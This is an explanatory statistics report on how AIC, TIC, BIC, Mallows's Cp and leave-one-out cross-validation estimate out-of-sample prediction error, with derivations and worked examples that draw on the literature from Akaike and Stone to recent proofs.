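# AIC, BIC and cross-validation as estimates of out-of-sample prediction error

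## Out-of-sample error and why a fitted model looks better than it is

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions with adjustable numbers called parameters, and fitting a model means using data to choose their values. Analysts usually have more than one candidate model. Someone studying how crop yield depends on rainfall might consider a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic, each with normally distributed scatter around the curve. When the purpose is prediction, the best candidate is the one that will predict new data most accurately. How well each candidate fits the existing data is a poor guide to this, because its parameters were chosen to fit those same data.

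Statisticians have two broad remedies. One measures how well the model fits and adds a penalty for its complexity. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) all have this form. The other, cross-validation, fits the model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. Both require a method of scoring predictions and a clear idea of which error to estimate.

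### Scoring a prediction

Suppose that n observations y₁, …, yₙ come independently from an unknown true distribution with density g. A candidate model is a set of densities f(y | θ), one for each value of θ, where θ contains all p estimated parameters, including any variance. Maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting, picks the value θ̂ that gives the observed data the highest probability density. Equivalently, it maximises the log-likelihood, the sum of log f(yᵢ | θ) over the observations.

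Each term in that sum is a log score: the natural logarithm of the density (for discrete outcomes, the probability) that the model gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.8 on a day when it rained scores −0.22, and one who gave it 0.2 scores −1.61. Multiplying by −2 turns these into losses of 0.45 and 3.22. From here on, every criterion is on this −2 scale, summed over the observations, so lower is better. The convention goes back to a 1973 paper by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. In a guide to that paper, also titled *Information Theory and an Extension of the Maximum Likelihood Principle*, de Leeuw (2011) remarks that Akaike arrived at minus two times the logarithm "somewhat mysteriously".

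The −2 scale does make one thing tidy. If the model is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the loss on a single observation is

log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / σ².

When σ² is fixed, the Gaussian log score depends on the prediction μ only through the squared error, in units of the variance. Squared error is therefore the Gaussian special case of the log score, and much of the theory below is easiest to understand in this case.

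The reason for preferring the logarithm to some other score is its link to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a fitted model it is

E[log g(Z)] − E[log f(Z | θ̂)],

where Z is a new observation from g and the expectation holds θ̂ fixed. The divergence is zero when the two densities coincide and positive otherwise. Its first term is unknown, but it is the same for every candidate, so it drops out of any comparison. The model with the best expected log score on new data is the model closest to the truth in this sense.

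### Using the same data twice

The best-fitting parameter, θ*, is the value of θ with the best expected log score on new data. We can't compute θ* without knowing g, but under mild conditions it exists even when no value of θ reproduces g. For example, if yield rises with rainfall and then levels off, every straight line is wrong, but one predicts better than the others, and θ* describes that line. As n grows, θ̂ converges to θ*, whether or not the model is right.

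The in-sample loss of the fitted model is −2 Σ log f(yᵢ | θ̂). Its out-of-sample error on the same scale is −2n E[log f(Z | θ̂)], the expected loss on n new observations. Optimism is the average amount by which the in-sample loss understates the out-of-sample error, over datasets of size n drawn from g.

Optimism cannot be negative, as we can see by comparing the in-sample loss and out-of-sample error of θ̂ with the loss at θ*. On the observed data, θ̂ does at least as well as θ*, because maximum likelihood chose it to minimize the loss there. On new data, θ̂ does at most as well as θ* on average, because θ* is by definition the value with the lowest expected loss. Since θ* does not depend on the sample, its expected loss is the same on old and new data. On average, then, the in-sample loss of θ̂ is no higher than the expected loss at θ*, and its out-of-sample error is no lower. De Leeuw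 points out that AIC has to correct for both gaps.

*Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) gives choosing the degree of a polynomial as a typical example of the problem, and observes that maximum likelihood invariably picks the highest dimension available. Suppose we fit polynomials to twenty points scattered about a gentle curve. Raising the degree cannot increase the in-sample squared error, because the previous curve is still available with the new coefficient set to zero. At degree nineteen the curve passes through all twenty points and the squared error is zero, whatever the data were. (If the model also estimates the variance, that estimate is zero too, and the loss on the −2 log-likelihood scale goes to minus infinity.) But the curve can swing wildly between the points, and it is useless as a forecast.

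For squared error, the optimism comes from the covariance between each observation and its own fitted value. Let ŷ be the fitted value for an observation y, and let ỹ be a fresh observation taken under the same conditions. When we expand and average (ỹ − ŷ)² and (y − ŷ)², the square terms match, but the cross terms differ by 2 Cov(y, ŷ) because ŷ depends on y and not on ỹ. The average of this difference over the sample is the optimism formula that Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) start from in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*. The optimism therefore depends on how strongly each observation affects its own prediction. Each observation has a weight of 1/20 in its own fitted value when we fit a flat line to twenty points, and a weight of 1 when we fit a degree-nineteen polynomial. For least squares, these weights add up to the number of coefficients, which is why it makes sense for a penalty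 to count parameters.

Optimism depends mainly on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data. In *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) fitted a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, with two parameters to a professional football player's 100 field-goal attempts from five distances. The fitted rule mispredicted 31 of the 100 kicks, and Efron estimated the optimism of that error rate at only 0.012. When he fitted the same model to 20 of the kicks, chosen at random, it mispredicted 8 of them and the estimated optimism rose to 0.066.

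Ding, Diao and colleagues (2020), in *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning*, ran a simulation with many more parameters. They generated 100 or 200 observations from a logistic regression on 100 predictors of steadily declining importance, then fitted fifty nested models, using the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to fifty. The in-sample loss improved as the models grew. The loss on new data improved and then got worse, and the turning point came at a bigger model in the larger sample. More data therefore justify a bigger model, but a better in-sample fit is not enough reason to choose the biggest one.

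### J and K

Outside least squares, the size of the optimism depends on how far θ̂ tends to be from θ* and on how much that distance increases prediction error. Two quantities describe this, each an average over single observations from g.

J is minus the expected second derivative of one observation's log-likelihood, taken at θ*. It measures curvature, so a large J means that the expected log score falls steeply as θ moves away from θ*. K is the variance of the first derivative at the same point. Statisticians call this derivative "the score", which is different from the log score. It gives the direction and strength of one observation's pull on the estimate. These pulls average to zero at θ*, and K measures how much they vary between observations. With p parameters, J and K are p × p matrices.

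Suppose the model is a normal distribution with variance fixed at 1, so only the mean μ needs estimating. The first derivative of the log-likelihood is y − μ and the second is −1, so J is 1 whatever the data, and K is the true variance of y. If that variance is 1, then J = K, but if it is 4, then K is 4 and the estimated mean varies more than the model implies. In general, J = K when the model is correctly specified, meaning that g is one of the distributions it can represent. Notation varies between authors. For example, Ding and colleagues write V for J, and J for K.

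### Three errors that share a name

"Out-of-sample error" can mean the error of the model fitted to this particular dataset, which matters to someone about to use the model. It can also mean the average error over all datasets of size n, which describes the fitting procedure and matters more to someone comparing procedures. In regression, it can also mean the error on new outcomes at the predictor values already in the dataset. In this report, the unqualified term means the average over datasets, measured on observations whose predictors and outcomes are both new.

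For linear regression by least squares with normal errors of constant variance, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, given the predictor values, the cross-validation estimate contains no information about whether a particular fit is better or worse than average by chance. This is because the estimated coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals. The true error of the fit depends on the sample only through the coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals. If two analysts collected separate outcomes at identical predictor values, each would learn as much about the error of their own model from the other's cross-validation as from their own. The same holds for Mallows's Cp, a penalty criterion for squared error that is closely related to AIC.

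Efron found something similar with binary data. In 100 simulated datasets of 20 observations each, the average true error rate was 0.342 and the average in-sample rate was 0.254, an optimism of 0.088. His formula estimated that average optimism nearly correctly, but neither it nor leave-one-out cross-validation tracked the optimism of individual fits. Across the datasets, their estimates had correlations of −0.84 and 0.03, respectively, with the actual optimism.

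How much the distinction between the fitted model's error and the average error over training sets matters depends on the number of parameters. If that number stays fixed as n grows, the gap between the two errors shrinks faster than the noise in any estimate of them, so the distinction matters less and less. Bates and colleagues show that if the number of parameters grows in proportion to n, the correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's error tends to zero.

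The distinction between old and new predictor values is a separate matter. A new case may fall where the sample was thin, so predicting it is usually harder. For least squares, Rosset and Tibshirani proved that the average error at new predictor values is never below the average error at the old ones, whatever the true curve, provided the noise is independent of the predictors. (They also show that heavy shrinkage of the coefficients, as in ridge regression, can reverse the order.) When the predictors are normally distributed and the linear model is right, the gap in squared error is

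(qσ² / n) × (q + 1) / (n − q − 1),

where q is the number of coefficients and σ² the noise variance. With 20 coefficients and 100 observations this is about 0.05σ², small beside an optimism of 0.4σ². With 20 coefficients and 30 observations it is about 1.56σ², more than the noise itself. Cp and AIC in their classical regression form aim at the error at the old predictor values and cross-validation aims at the error at new ones, so in small samples the two can disagree without either having gone wrong.

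### Computing a penalty or holding data out

Testing on held-out data and correcting the in-sample fit are both older than the criteria now in use. Stone's *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974) recounts that in 1931 Larson randomly split the sample of an educational study, built a predictor on one part, and measured how far the multiple correlation shrank on the other. Larson's inferences from this shrinkage, which Stone calls reckless, provoked Wherry to derive the adjusted R² the same year, a correction that needs no second sample. In 1941 Horst found a similar drop when trying to predict success in marriage.

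A single split wastes data, since the test part contributes nothing to the fit. In 1968 Mosteller and Tukey described a method that avoids this waste. It sets aside one case, fits the model to the rest, tests it on the case set aside, and repeats this for every case, which "squeezes the data almost dry". Stone used this leave-one-out score to choose between predictors as well as to assess them. He warned that assessing a predictor chosen this way requires a second layer of omission, so that the assessment is not in-sample. Seymour Geisser reached the same method independently, partly for philosophical reasons. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, Geisser (1975) argued that statistics should spend less effort on statements about parameters and more on statements about things one can observe.

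Akaike's 1973 paper took the route of computing a penalty. He worked out how far, on average, the maximised log-likelihood overstates the expected log-likelihood on new data, and subtracted it. On the −2 scale the result is

AIC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood + 2p.

AIC was the first model selection criterion to gain wide acceptance, according to a review article, *The Akaike information criterion* (2019). De Leeuw attributes its head start over cross-validation partly to computing. Programs already printed the maximised likelihood, so AIC required no extra fitting, while leave-one-out appeared to require a lot of tedious refitting.

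Akaike's count of parameters relies on the model being right, or nearly so. Kei Takeuchi removed that condition in 1976 by replacing 2p with 2 × trace(J⁻¹K), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Sadanori Konishi sets out the derivation and credits it to Takeuchi in a Japanese-language review, 小西 (2019), *情報量規準AICの統計科学に果たしてきた役割*. Takeuchi had not published it in English, and his criterion, TIC, remains much less familiar than AIC. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, arrived at the same correction a year later by working out how leave-one-out cross-validation behaves in large samples.

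Schwarz's 1978 criterion, now called BIC, has the same form as AIC, with a penalty of p × ln n in place of 2p, but its derivation does not involve optimism. Schwarz put a prior probability on each model, asked which model is most probable given the data, and kept the leading terms of the answer for large n.

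## How TIC and AIC correct the in-sample fit

The penalties in TIC and AIC are large-sample formulas for the optimism. TIC comes first because AIC is a special case of it. The argument uses little more than a second-order Taylor expansion.

### The gap on either side of θ*

Write L(θ) for the in-sample loss −2 Σ log f(yᵢ | θ), and D(θ) for the expected loss on n new observations, −2n E[log f(Z | θ)]. The optimism is then the average of D(θ̂) − L(θ̂). Inserting θ* gives

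D(θ̂) − L(θ̂) = [L(θ*) − L(θ̂)] + [D(θ*) − L(θ*)] + [D(θ̂) − D(θ*)].

The two outer brackets produce the optimism. L(θ*) − L(θ̂) is how much better θ̂ fits the old data than θ* does, and D(θ̂) − D(θ*) is how much worse it predicts new data. The middle bracket averages to zero because θ* does not depend on the data.

Take the gain on the old data first. L has its minimum at θ̂, so its slope there is zero, and the leading term in a move from θ̂ to θ* is half the second derivative times the squared distance. L adds up n observations, each with an average second derivative of 2J near θ*, so for large n its second derivative is close to 2nJ. The gain is therefore about

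n (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ J (θ̂ − θ*).

For the loss on new data, we expand D around its minimum, θ*. The slope is zero there and the second derivative is exactly 2nJ, so the loss comes to the same expression as the overfitting. The two amounts approximately agree in each large dataset, not just on average. *The Overfitting Principles Supporting AIC* (Findley, 1993) made this agreement the centre of the theory, in which a model overfits its own data by about as much as it loses in accuracy on an independent copy of them.

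It remains to find how far θ̂ tends to land from θ*. Let S be the sum over the sample of the first derivatives of log f(yᵢ | θ), taken at θ*. At θ̂ the same sum is zero. Moving from θ* to θ̂ changes it by about −nJ(θ̂ − θ*), so

θ̂ − θ* ≈ J⁻¹S / n.

Each observation contributes a first derivative with mean zero and variance K, so their sum S has variance nK, and √n(θ̂ − θ*) has covariance J⁻¹KJ⁻¹, known as the sandwich formula. The estimate varies more when the first derivatives vary more (a larger K) and less when the curvature is sharper (a larger J).

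With a single parameter, the average of n(θ̂ − θ*)²J is then J × K/J², or K/J. With several, it is the trace of J × J⁻¹KJ⁻¹, which equals trace(J⁻¹K). The gain on the old data and the loss on new data each contribute that much, so the optimism is about 2 × trace(J⁻¹K), and

TIC = −2 × maximised log-likelihood + 2 × trace(J⁻¹K).

Takeuchi wrote the 1976 article for the magazine *Sūri Kagaku* to explain the mathematical basis of AIC, according to *On the Problem of Model Selection Based on the Data* (Takeuchi, 2020), the English chapter that grew out of the article.

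In practice J and K are unknown, so the analyst estimates them, usually with sample averages based on each observation's first and second derivatives at θ̂. Shibata (1989) showed in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection* that for a normal distribution with estimated mean and variance, the trace is (1 + κ)/2, where κ is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. Normal data have κ = 3, which gives 2, the number of parameters, while heavier tails give more. Shibata also noted that if observations are independent but differ in distribution, as in regression at given predictor values, their first derivatives need not each have mean zero at θ*, and the estimate of K tends to be too large. He thought this error was in the safe direction because it adds to the penalty on models that fit badly.

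### Why the penalty becomes a parameter count

A density integrates to one whatever the value of its parameter:

∫ f(y | θ) dy = 1.

Take a single parameter and differentiate both sides with respect to it. The derivative of f is f times the derivative of log f, so

∫ (log f)′ f dy = 0.

Differentiating once more, by the product rule, gives

∫ (log f)″ f dy + ∫ [(log f)′]² f dy = 0.

Both integrals are averages over data that the model itself generates. One is the average second derivative of the log-likelihood, and the other is the variance of the first derivative, since its mean is zero. So the variance of the first derivative equals minus the average second derivative. This is the information identity, and the common value is the Fisher information. The same steps work for a matrix of derivatives.

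J and K are averages over data from the true distribution g. If the model is correctly specified, g is f(· | θ*), so the information matrix identity gives J = K. Then J⁻¹K is the p × p identity matrix, its trace is p, and TIC becomes AIC.

When g lies outside the model, the identity would still hold for data drawn from the model, but it does not constrain J and K.

Akaike had derived his correction differently, three years before Takeuchi. As de Leeuw reconstructs the 1973 argument, Akaike considered nested candidates inside one large model that contains the truth. He concentrated on candidates that are "not too false", meaning wrong by about as much as sampling error could hide. A grossly wrong candidate is easy to detect from its likelihood, and ordinary chi-squared theory is enough for one that is practically true. For the candidates in between, Akaike measured distance with the Fisher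 information and used Pythagoras's theorem to split the error of a fitted candidate into the distance from the truth to the candidate and the distance from there to the estimate. Replacing chi-squared variables by their means gave a correction of 2k − m, where k is the number of parameters in the candidate and m the number in the large model. Since m is the same for every candidate, it doesn't affect the comparison. De Leeuw calls this an ideas paper. It gives expansions without precise regularity conditions and mixes exact and approximate statements.

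In 1974 Akaike restated the criterion and described p as the number of independently adjusted parameters. Two coefficients that are forced to be equal therefore count as one parameter.

### One parameter, and what the penalty gets right

With one parameter and a correct model, the gain on the old data and the loss on new data each average 1 on the −2 log-likelihood scale, or half a unit of log-likelihood. The lecture notes *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) generalize this to p parameters, with an average gain of p/2 units of log-likelihood in sample and an average loss of p/2 out of sample.

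The mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 is a good check because the calculation is exact. The fitted mean is the sample average ȳ, and the best-fitting value is the true mean μ*. Compared with using μ*, using ȳ lowers the in-sample loss by n(ȳ − μ*)² and raises the out-of-sample error by the same amount. The variance of ȳ is 1/n, so each change averages 1. If n = 25 and ȳ is 0.2 above μ*, which is one standard error, each change is 1. If ȳ is two standard errors away, each change is 4. The penalty is 2 in both cases because it is the sum of the two changes averaged over samples.

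The term D(θ*) − L(θ*) is a much bigger source of noise. It averages zero, but in this example its standard deviation is √(2n), about 14 when n = 100, compared with a penalty of 2. Findley shows that, in general, AIC's estimate of the error of one particular fit is off by an amount that grows like √n. AIC is unbiased only in the sense that these deviations average out.

That noise can cancel when we compare models. Suppose that the larger of two nested models adds one parameter whose best value is zero. Both models then have the same best-fitting density, and so the same D(θ*) − L(θ*), which cancels when we subtract one AIC from the other. Findley also shows that the useless parameter improves the in-sample fit by nearly the same amount as it worsens predictions. So the difference in AIC is correct on average, but from sample to sample it moves in the direction opposite to the actual difference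 in prediction error. The extra parameter lowers AIC exactly in those samples where estimating it does the most harm, which happens about 16% of the time when samples are large.

Now suppose the extra parameter is useful, so that including it lowers D(θ*) by δ. If the models are close to correct, estimating the parameter raises the average loss on new data by 1, so including it improves prediction when δ is greater than 1. In sample, the parameter lowers the loss by δ + 1 on average. AIC adds a penalty of 2, which leaves an average improvement of δ − 1, the same as on new data. A penalty of 1 would offset only the in-sample gain from estimating the parameter and would leave out the added loss on new data.

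Since δ is n times the improvement per observation, it grows with n, and so should the best model. By Ding and colleagues' rough calculation, the best number of parameters grows like the logarithm of n if the error at θ* shrinks geometrically as parameters are added, and estimating them adds error proportional to their number divided by n.

### Gaussian regression and Mallows's Cp

For linear regression with normal errors, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is RSS/n, where RSS is the residual sum of squares. With that estimate in place, the squared errors divided by the variance add up to exactly n, whatever the data. Hence

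−2 × maximised log-likelihood = n ln(RSS/n) + n ln(2π) + n.

The last two terms are the same for every candidate, so analysts usually drop them and write

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2p.

Here p includes the variance, so a straight line has p = 3. Leaving the variance out doesn't change any comparison if every candidate model estimates one. An extra coefficient lowers AIC when it multiplies the residual sum of squares (RSS) by less than e^(−2/n), so it has to reduce RSS by more than about 2% with 100 observations and about 9.5% with 20.

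Dropping constants is safe only among models for the same outcome on the same scale. Comparing a normal model for crop yield with a normal model for the logarithm of yield requires first converting the second into a density for yield. Shibata treats the choice of a transformation in this way. The conversion adds to the second model's AIC −2 times the summed logarithm of the transformation's derivative, which for the logarithm is 2 Σ ln yᵢ. Without this correction, the two AICs are on different scales and can't be compared.

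If we know the error variance σ², the loss is RSS/σ² plus a constant, and the only parameters to estimate are the q coefficients. AIC is then RSS/σ² + 2q, up to that constant. Mallows's Cp is

Cp = RSS/σ² − n + 2q,

which ranks models identically. In practice σ² is an estimate, commonly from the largest candidate, and the same estimate serves for all the models.

Cp can be derived without assuming normal errors or a large sample. Let B be the sum of squared differences between the true means and the model's best approximation to them, at the predictor values in the data. RSS averages (n − q)σ² + B, because fitting q coefficients lowers it by qσ² on average. The squared distance of the fitted values from the true means averages qσ² + B. Substituting the average RSS into Cp gives q + B/σ², which is this average squared distance divided by σ². A model that leaves out no terms has B = 0 and a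 Cp near q, and a Cp well above q is a sign of missing terms.

When the variance is unknown, AIC and Cp nearly agree as long as RSS/n is close to σ², because ln(RSS/n) is then approximately ln σ² + RSS/(nσ²) − 1. They diverge when a candidate fits so badly that RSS/n is far above σ². They also diverge when it has so many coefficients that RSS/n falls far below σ², which is the situation AICc is meant for. Akaike pointed out the link between AIC and Cp in the 1973 paper.

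### What the derivation assumes

The expansions require a log-likelihood with two derivatives, which some standard models lack. For example, the log density of the Laplace distribution is a straight line on either side of its centre. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) notes that the Laplace log-likelihood has no derivative at the data points and, when n is even, is flat around its maximum. Away from the data points, its second derivative with respect to the centre is zero, so averaging second derivatives over the sample would make that entry of J zero and the penalty infinite. J can instead be defined from the curvature of the expected log-likelihood, which is still smoothly curved, but the step for the old data then needs a different proof.

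There must also be a single θ*, and it must not be on the edge of the range of allowed values. If it is on the edge, as when the best value of a variance component is zero, θ̂ can differ from θ* in only one direction, and the slope at the minimum may not be zero. If several parameter values give the same density, J has no inverse.

TIC and AIC assume that the number of parameters stays fixed while n grows, so that θ̂ gets close to θ* and the terms beyond second order become negligible. They also assume that new observations come from the same distribution g as the old ones, so the penalty does not account for any change in the distribution after the sample was taken.

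The simplest version of the argument assumes independent observations. The result extends to many kinds of dependent data, but Findley gives a case in which it fails. The data are a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus new noise, and the model predicts each value as a constant times the previous one. The best constant is 1. Because the values wander further and further from zero, the curvature of the observed log-likelihood does not converge to its expected value, and the gain on the old data does not equal the loss on new data. Findley reports large-sample averages of about 1.1 for the gain and 6.2 for the loss, so a penalty that assumed they were equal would be far too small.

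### Whether the averages converge

The derivation above shows that the neglected terms are small in nearly every large dataset, but it then assumes that their average is also small, which does not follow. For example, a quantity that equals n² with probability 1/n and is otherwise zero is almost always zero when n is large, yet its average is n. The same objection applies to the sandwich formula, since an estimate can be approximately normal in large samples without its variance converging to the variance of that normal distribution.

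In logistic regression, any finite sample has some chance, usually tiny, that the predictors separate the yes outcomes perfectly from the no outcomes. Maximum likelihood then pushes the coefficients towards infinity, and the fitted model gives probability zero to some outcomes that can occur. Because of these rare datasets, the average out-of-sample error on the log score, taken over all possible datasets, is infinite at every sample size. AIC for logistic regression therefore estimates an average that leaves those datasets out.

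Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection*, argue that the standard proofs pass over this step. They list well-known textbooks, including Burnham and Anderson's and Claeskens and Hjort's, which in their reading simply assume that the averages converge. Their own proof divides the out-of-sample error into the average in-sample loss, the gain on the old data and the loss on new data, as above, and then bounds the average of every remainder. It needs four conditions:

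- The log-likelihood is twice differentiable.
- Its second derivatives change smoothly with θ, at a rate whose sample average has a bounded fourth moment.
- The first and second derivatives, summed over the sample and suitably scaled, have bounded variances.
- The estimation error √n(θ̂ − θ*) has a bounded fourth moment, and the part of it that the linear approximation J⁻¹S/√n misses vanishes in mean square.

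Under these conditions, they prove that the difference between the average of TIC and the out-of-sample error tends to zero. The same holds for AIC if J − K also tends to zero. The conditions cover independent observations and some forms of dependence.

The fourth condition is the most demanding, because it assumes that the estimator itself behaves well. Logistic regression with unrestricted coefficients violates it. Li and colleagues give a lemma for checking it from simpler conditions, mainly that the first derivatives have bounded eighth moments. Their proof of the lemma also uses a bound on the inverse of the observed curvature, which is not among the stated conditions, and that inverse blows up when a sample is nearly separable. Their theorem states its conditions clearly, but showing that a particular model meets them may require further proof.

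Findley had already described the same difficulty in 1993 and proved that the averages converge for independent data from exponential families, which include the normal and Poisson distributions, and for a standard class of Gaussian time-series models. Findley assumed that the model was correct and confined the parameters to a closed, bounded region, which rules out runaway estimates. Li and colleagues need neither restriction, so their result is more useful for TIC, which is meant to work even when the model is wrong.

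## Why leave-one-out cross-validation gives the same answer as TIC

TIC adds an estimate of the optimism to the in-sample loss. Leave-one-out cross-validation keeps the optimism from arising, because each observation gets its score from a model fitted to the other n − 1. If θ̂₋ᵢ is the maximum likelihood estimate without observation i, the total on the −2 scale is

LOO = −2 Σ log f(yᵢ | θ̂₋ᵢ).

Leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) can be computed without knowing J or K, yet in large samples it gives nearly the same number as TIC. Stone explained why in a four-page note.

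### Deleting one observation

Write sᵢ for the first derivative of log f(yᵢ | θ) at θ̂. The n values of sᵢ add up to zero, because θ̂ maximises the log-likelihood. Without observation i the rest add up to −sᵢ, so the estimate has to move until the sum is zero again. A small move δ changes the sum by about −nJδ, just as in the derivation of TIC. Setting −sᵢ − nJδ to zero gives

θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ ≈ −J⁻¹sᵢ / n.

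The minus sign appears because deleting an observation removes its influence on the estimate. To first order, the log score of observation i changes by sᵢᵀ times this shift, which is −sᵢᵀJ⁻¹sᵢ / n. This change can't be positive, so to this order no observation scores better when it is left out.

With a single parameter, the changes add up to −Σsᵢ² / (nJ). The average of sᵢ² tends to K, so the total tends to −K/J. With several parameters it tends to −trace(J⁻¹K). Multiplying by −2 gives

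LOO ≈ −2 × maximised log-likelihood + 2 × trace(J⁻¹K),

which is TIC. Takeuchi's route needed two halves, the gain on the old data and the loss on new data. Deletion produces the whole correction in one step, because it removes the influence of each observation on its own prediction.

The argument so far does not require the model to be right. Stone waits until his last step to assume that the true distribution of y given x belongs to the model. Then J = K, the trace is p and LOO agrees with AIC. He adds that weaker assumptions are enough for particular models. For example, in a normal model with variance fixed at 1, the trace for the mean is still p whenever the true variance is 1, whatever the shape of the distribution.

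### A mean with the variance fixed at 1

For that model the whole argument is school algebra. Let S now be the sum of squared deviations Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², which is the in-sample loss once we drop the constant n log 2π. The mean of the other n − 1 observations is (nȳ − yᵢ)/(n − 1), so

yᵢ − ȳ₋ᵢ = (yᵢ − ȳ) × n/(n − 1).

Every held-out error is the ordinary residual stretched by the same factor, and therefore

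LOO = S (n/(n − 1))².

For TIC, J is 1 and the sample estimate of K is S/n, so TIC = S + 2S/n. AIC counts one parameter and equals S + 2. With 50 observations:

| S | LOO | TIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 104.12 | 104 | 102 |
| 50 | 52.06 | 52 | 52 |

When S is 50, the data scatter about as much as the model assumes, and LOO, TIC and AIC agree. When S is 100, the sample variance is about 2, and only AIC still has a penalty of 2. As n grows, the gap between LOO and TIC, about 3S/n², disappears, but the gap of 2(S/n − 1) between TIC and AIC remains.

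If the true variance is 2, the expected loss of ȳ on 50 new observations is 51 × 2 = 102. Over repeated samples, LOO averages 102.04, TIC 101.92 and AIC 100. LOO is slightly high because it scores means of 49 observations, which are a little less accurate than a mean of 50. For any model, when the observations are independent, the average of LOO is exactly n times the expected loss per observation of the model fitted to n − 1 observations.

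### Regression without refitting

Least squares has a similar shortcut. Let ŷ₋ᵢ be the prediction for case i from a fit without it. Now put case i back, but with ŷ₋ᵢ in place of its real outcome. The fit doesn't change, because the added point lies exactly on it. Then restore the real outcome. The outcome moves by yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ, and the fitted value follows by hᵢ times as much, where hᵢ is the leverage of the case, meaning the weight of an outcome in its own fitted value. So ŷᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ = hᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ), and rearranging gives

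yᵢ − ŷ₋ᵢ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ).

A single fit therefore gives all n held-out errors. For a sample mean, every leverage is 1/n, which gives the factor n/(n − 1). For a straight line through twenty evenly spaced points, the leverage is about 0.05 in the middle and 0.19 at either end, so a residual of 1 becomes a held-out error of about 1.05 in the middle and 1.23 at the ends.

If the model fixes the error variance at 1, LOO is the sum of the squared held-out errors, plus a constant. Each held-out error is eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where eᵢ is the ordinary residual and hᵢ is the leverage. When the leverages are small, 1/(1 − hᵢ)² is close to 1 + 2hᵢ, so, apart from the constant, LOO exceeds the residual sum of squares by about 2 Σ hᵢeᵢ². This term is exactly TIC's penalty with sample averages in place of J and K. The leverages add up to q, the number of coefficients, so if the outcomes have the same variance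 σ² everywhere, the penalty is close to 2qσ², as in Mallows's Cp. The penalty is larger if outcomes scatter more where the leverage is high.

The shortcut also shows roughly when the large-sample argument becomes unreliable. At a leverage of 0.19 the exact multiplier is 1.51 and the approximation gives 1.37. At 0.5 they are 4 and 2. For the degree-nineteen polynomial through twenty points, every leverage is 1 and every residual is 0, so the formula gives 0/0, as it should, because the nineteen points left after removing one can't determine twenty coefficients.

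When the variance is also estimated, deleting a case changes the estimate. The residual sum of squares without case i is RSS − eᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ), which still requires only one fit, and dividing it by n − 1 gives the variance to use in the held-out log score.

### From a sketch to a theorem

Stone claimed only to have established the result "heuristically". He listed the limits one can expect to hold, namely that θ̂ and each θ̂₋ᵢ approach θ* and that the sample averages behind J and K converge. The argument is weakest where it adds up n approximations, one for each left-out observation. Convergence of θ̂₋ᵢ to θ* for any given i doesn't guarantee that the worst of the n cases is close, especially since n grows with the sample. Leaving out an extreme observation might move the estimate by much more than the formula allows.

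Dæhlen, Hjort and Hobæk Haff (2026) note that textbooks tend to repeat Stone's informal argument, and they know of no earlier formal proof. Theorem 6 of their paper, *The asymptotic effect of tuning parameters*, gives one. It assumes that the observations are independent and identically distributed and that all the estimates, with and without each case, lie in a closed and bounded set on which the expected curvature is bounded away from zero. Functions of the data alone must also bound the loss and its first and second derivatives at every parameter value, and most of these functions must have finite fourth moments. Under these conditions, the difference between LOO and TIC tends to zero in probability. The key step bounds each shift θ̂₋ᵢ − θ̂ by a factor of order 1/n, the same for every case, times a function of observation i only. This controls all n shifts at once, which Stone's argument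 did not do.

The conditions are sufficient but stricter than some models need. In the example of the mean, a finite variance is enough to make the gap of about 3S/n² vanish. The theorem also concerns single datasets rather than averages over datasets. To conclude that LOO has the right average, Dæhlen and colleagues add an assumption (uniform integrability) that rules out the rare but enormous losses that cause problems in the standard proofs for AIC and TIC.

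A rigorous result of the same kind already existed for Bayesian prediction, which averages the model's densities over the posterior of the parameters instead of plugging in one estimate. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that Bayesian leave-one-out agrees in large samples with WAIC, a criterion whose penalty is the posterior variance of each observation's log-likelihood, summed over the sample. In an ordinary model the posterior covariance is about J⁻¹/n, so each of these variances is about sᵢᵀJ⁻¹sᵢ/n, which is also how much deleting an observation lowers its log score in Stone's argument. Dæhlen and colleagues add a proof for maximum likelihood and similar estimators.

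### Fitting with one loss and scoring with another

Theorem 6 also applies when an analyst fits a model one way and scores it another. Suppose the estimate solves Σφ(yᵢ, θ) = 0 for some smooth function φ, and the analyst scores predictions with some smooth loss. Let J be minus the expected derivative of φ, and let C be the expected product of φ and the slope of the loss, both at the value of θ that the estimate approaches. The summed leave-one-out loss then exceeds the summed in-sample loss by about −trace(J⁻¹C). With maximum likelihood and the log score, the slope of the loss is −2 times φ, so C = −2K and the difference is the TIC penalty, 2 trace(J⁻¹K).

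The fitting and scoring losses differ if we estimate a mean by the sample average but score it by the fourth power of the error. Here φ is y − μ, J is 1, and the slope of the loss is −4(y − μ)³, so the correction is four times the fourth central moment, or 12 for standard normal data. The algebra for the mean gives the same correction, because the stretching factor is now (n/(n − 1))⁴, which is about 1 + 4/n.

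The formula is older than the 2026 proof. Commenges, Proust-Lima and colleagues (2012), in *A universal approximate cross-validation criterion and its asymptotic distribution*, derived it by expanding each held-out loss, though they bounded the remainders one observation at a time. They mainly applied it to outcomes in ordered categories. Analysts often treat such outcomes as continuous to make fitting easier, and then need to judge the fitted model by the probability it gives to each category.

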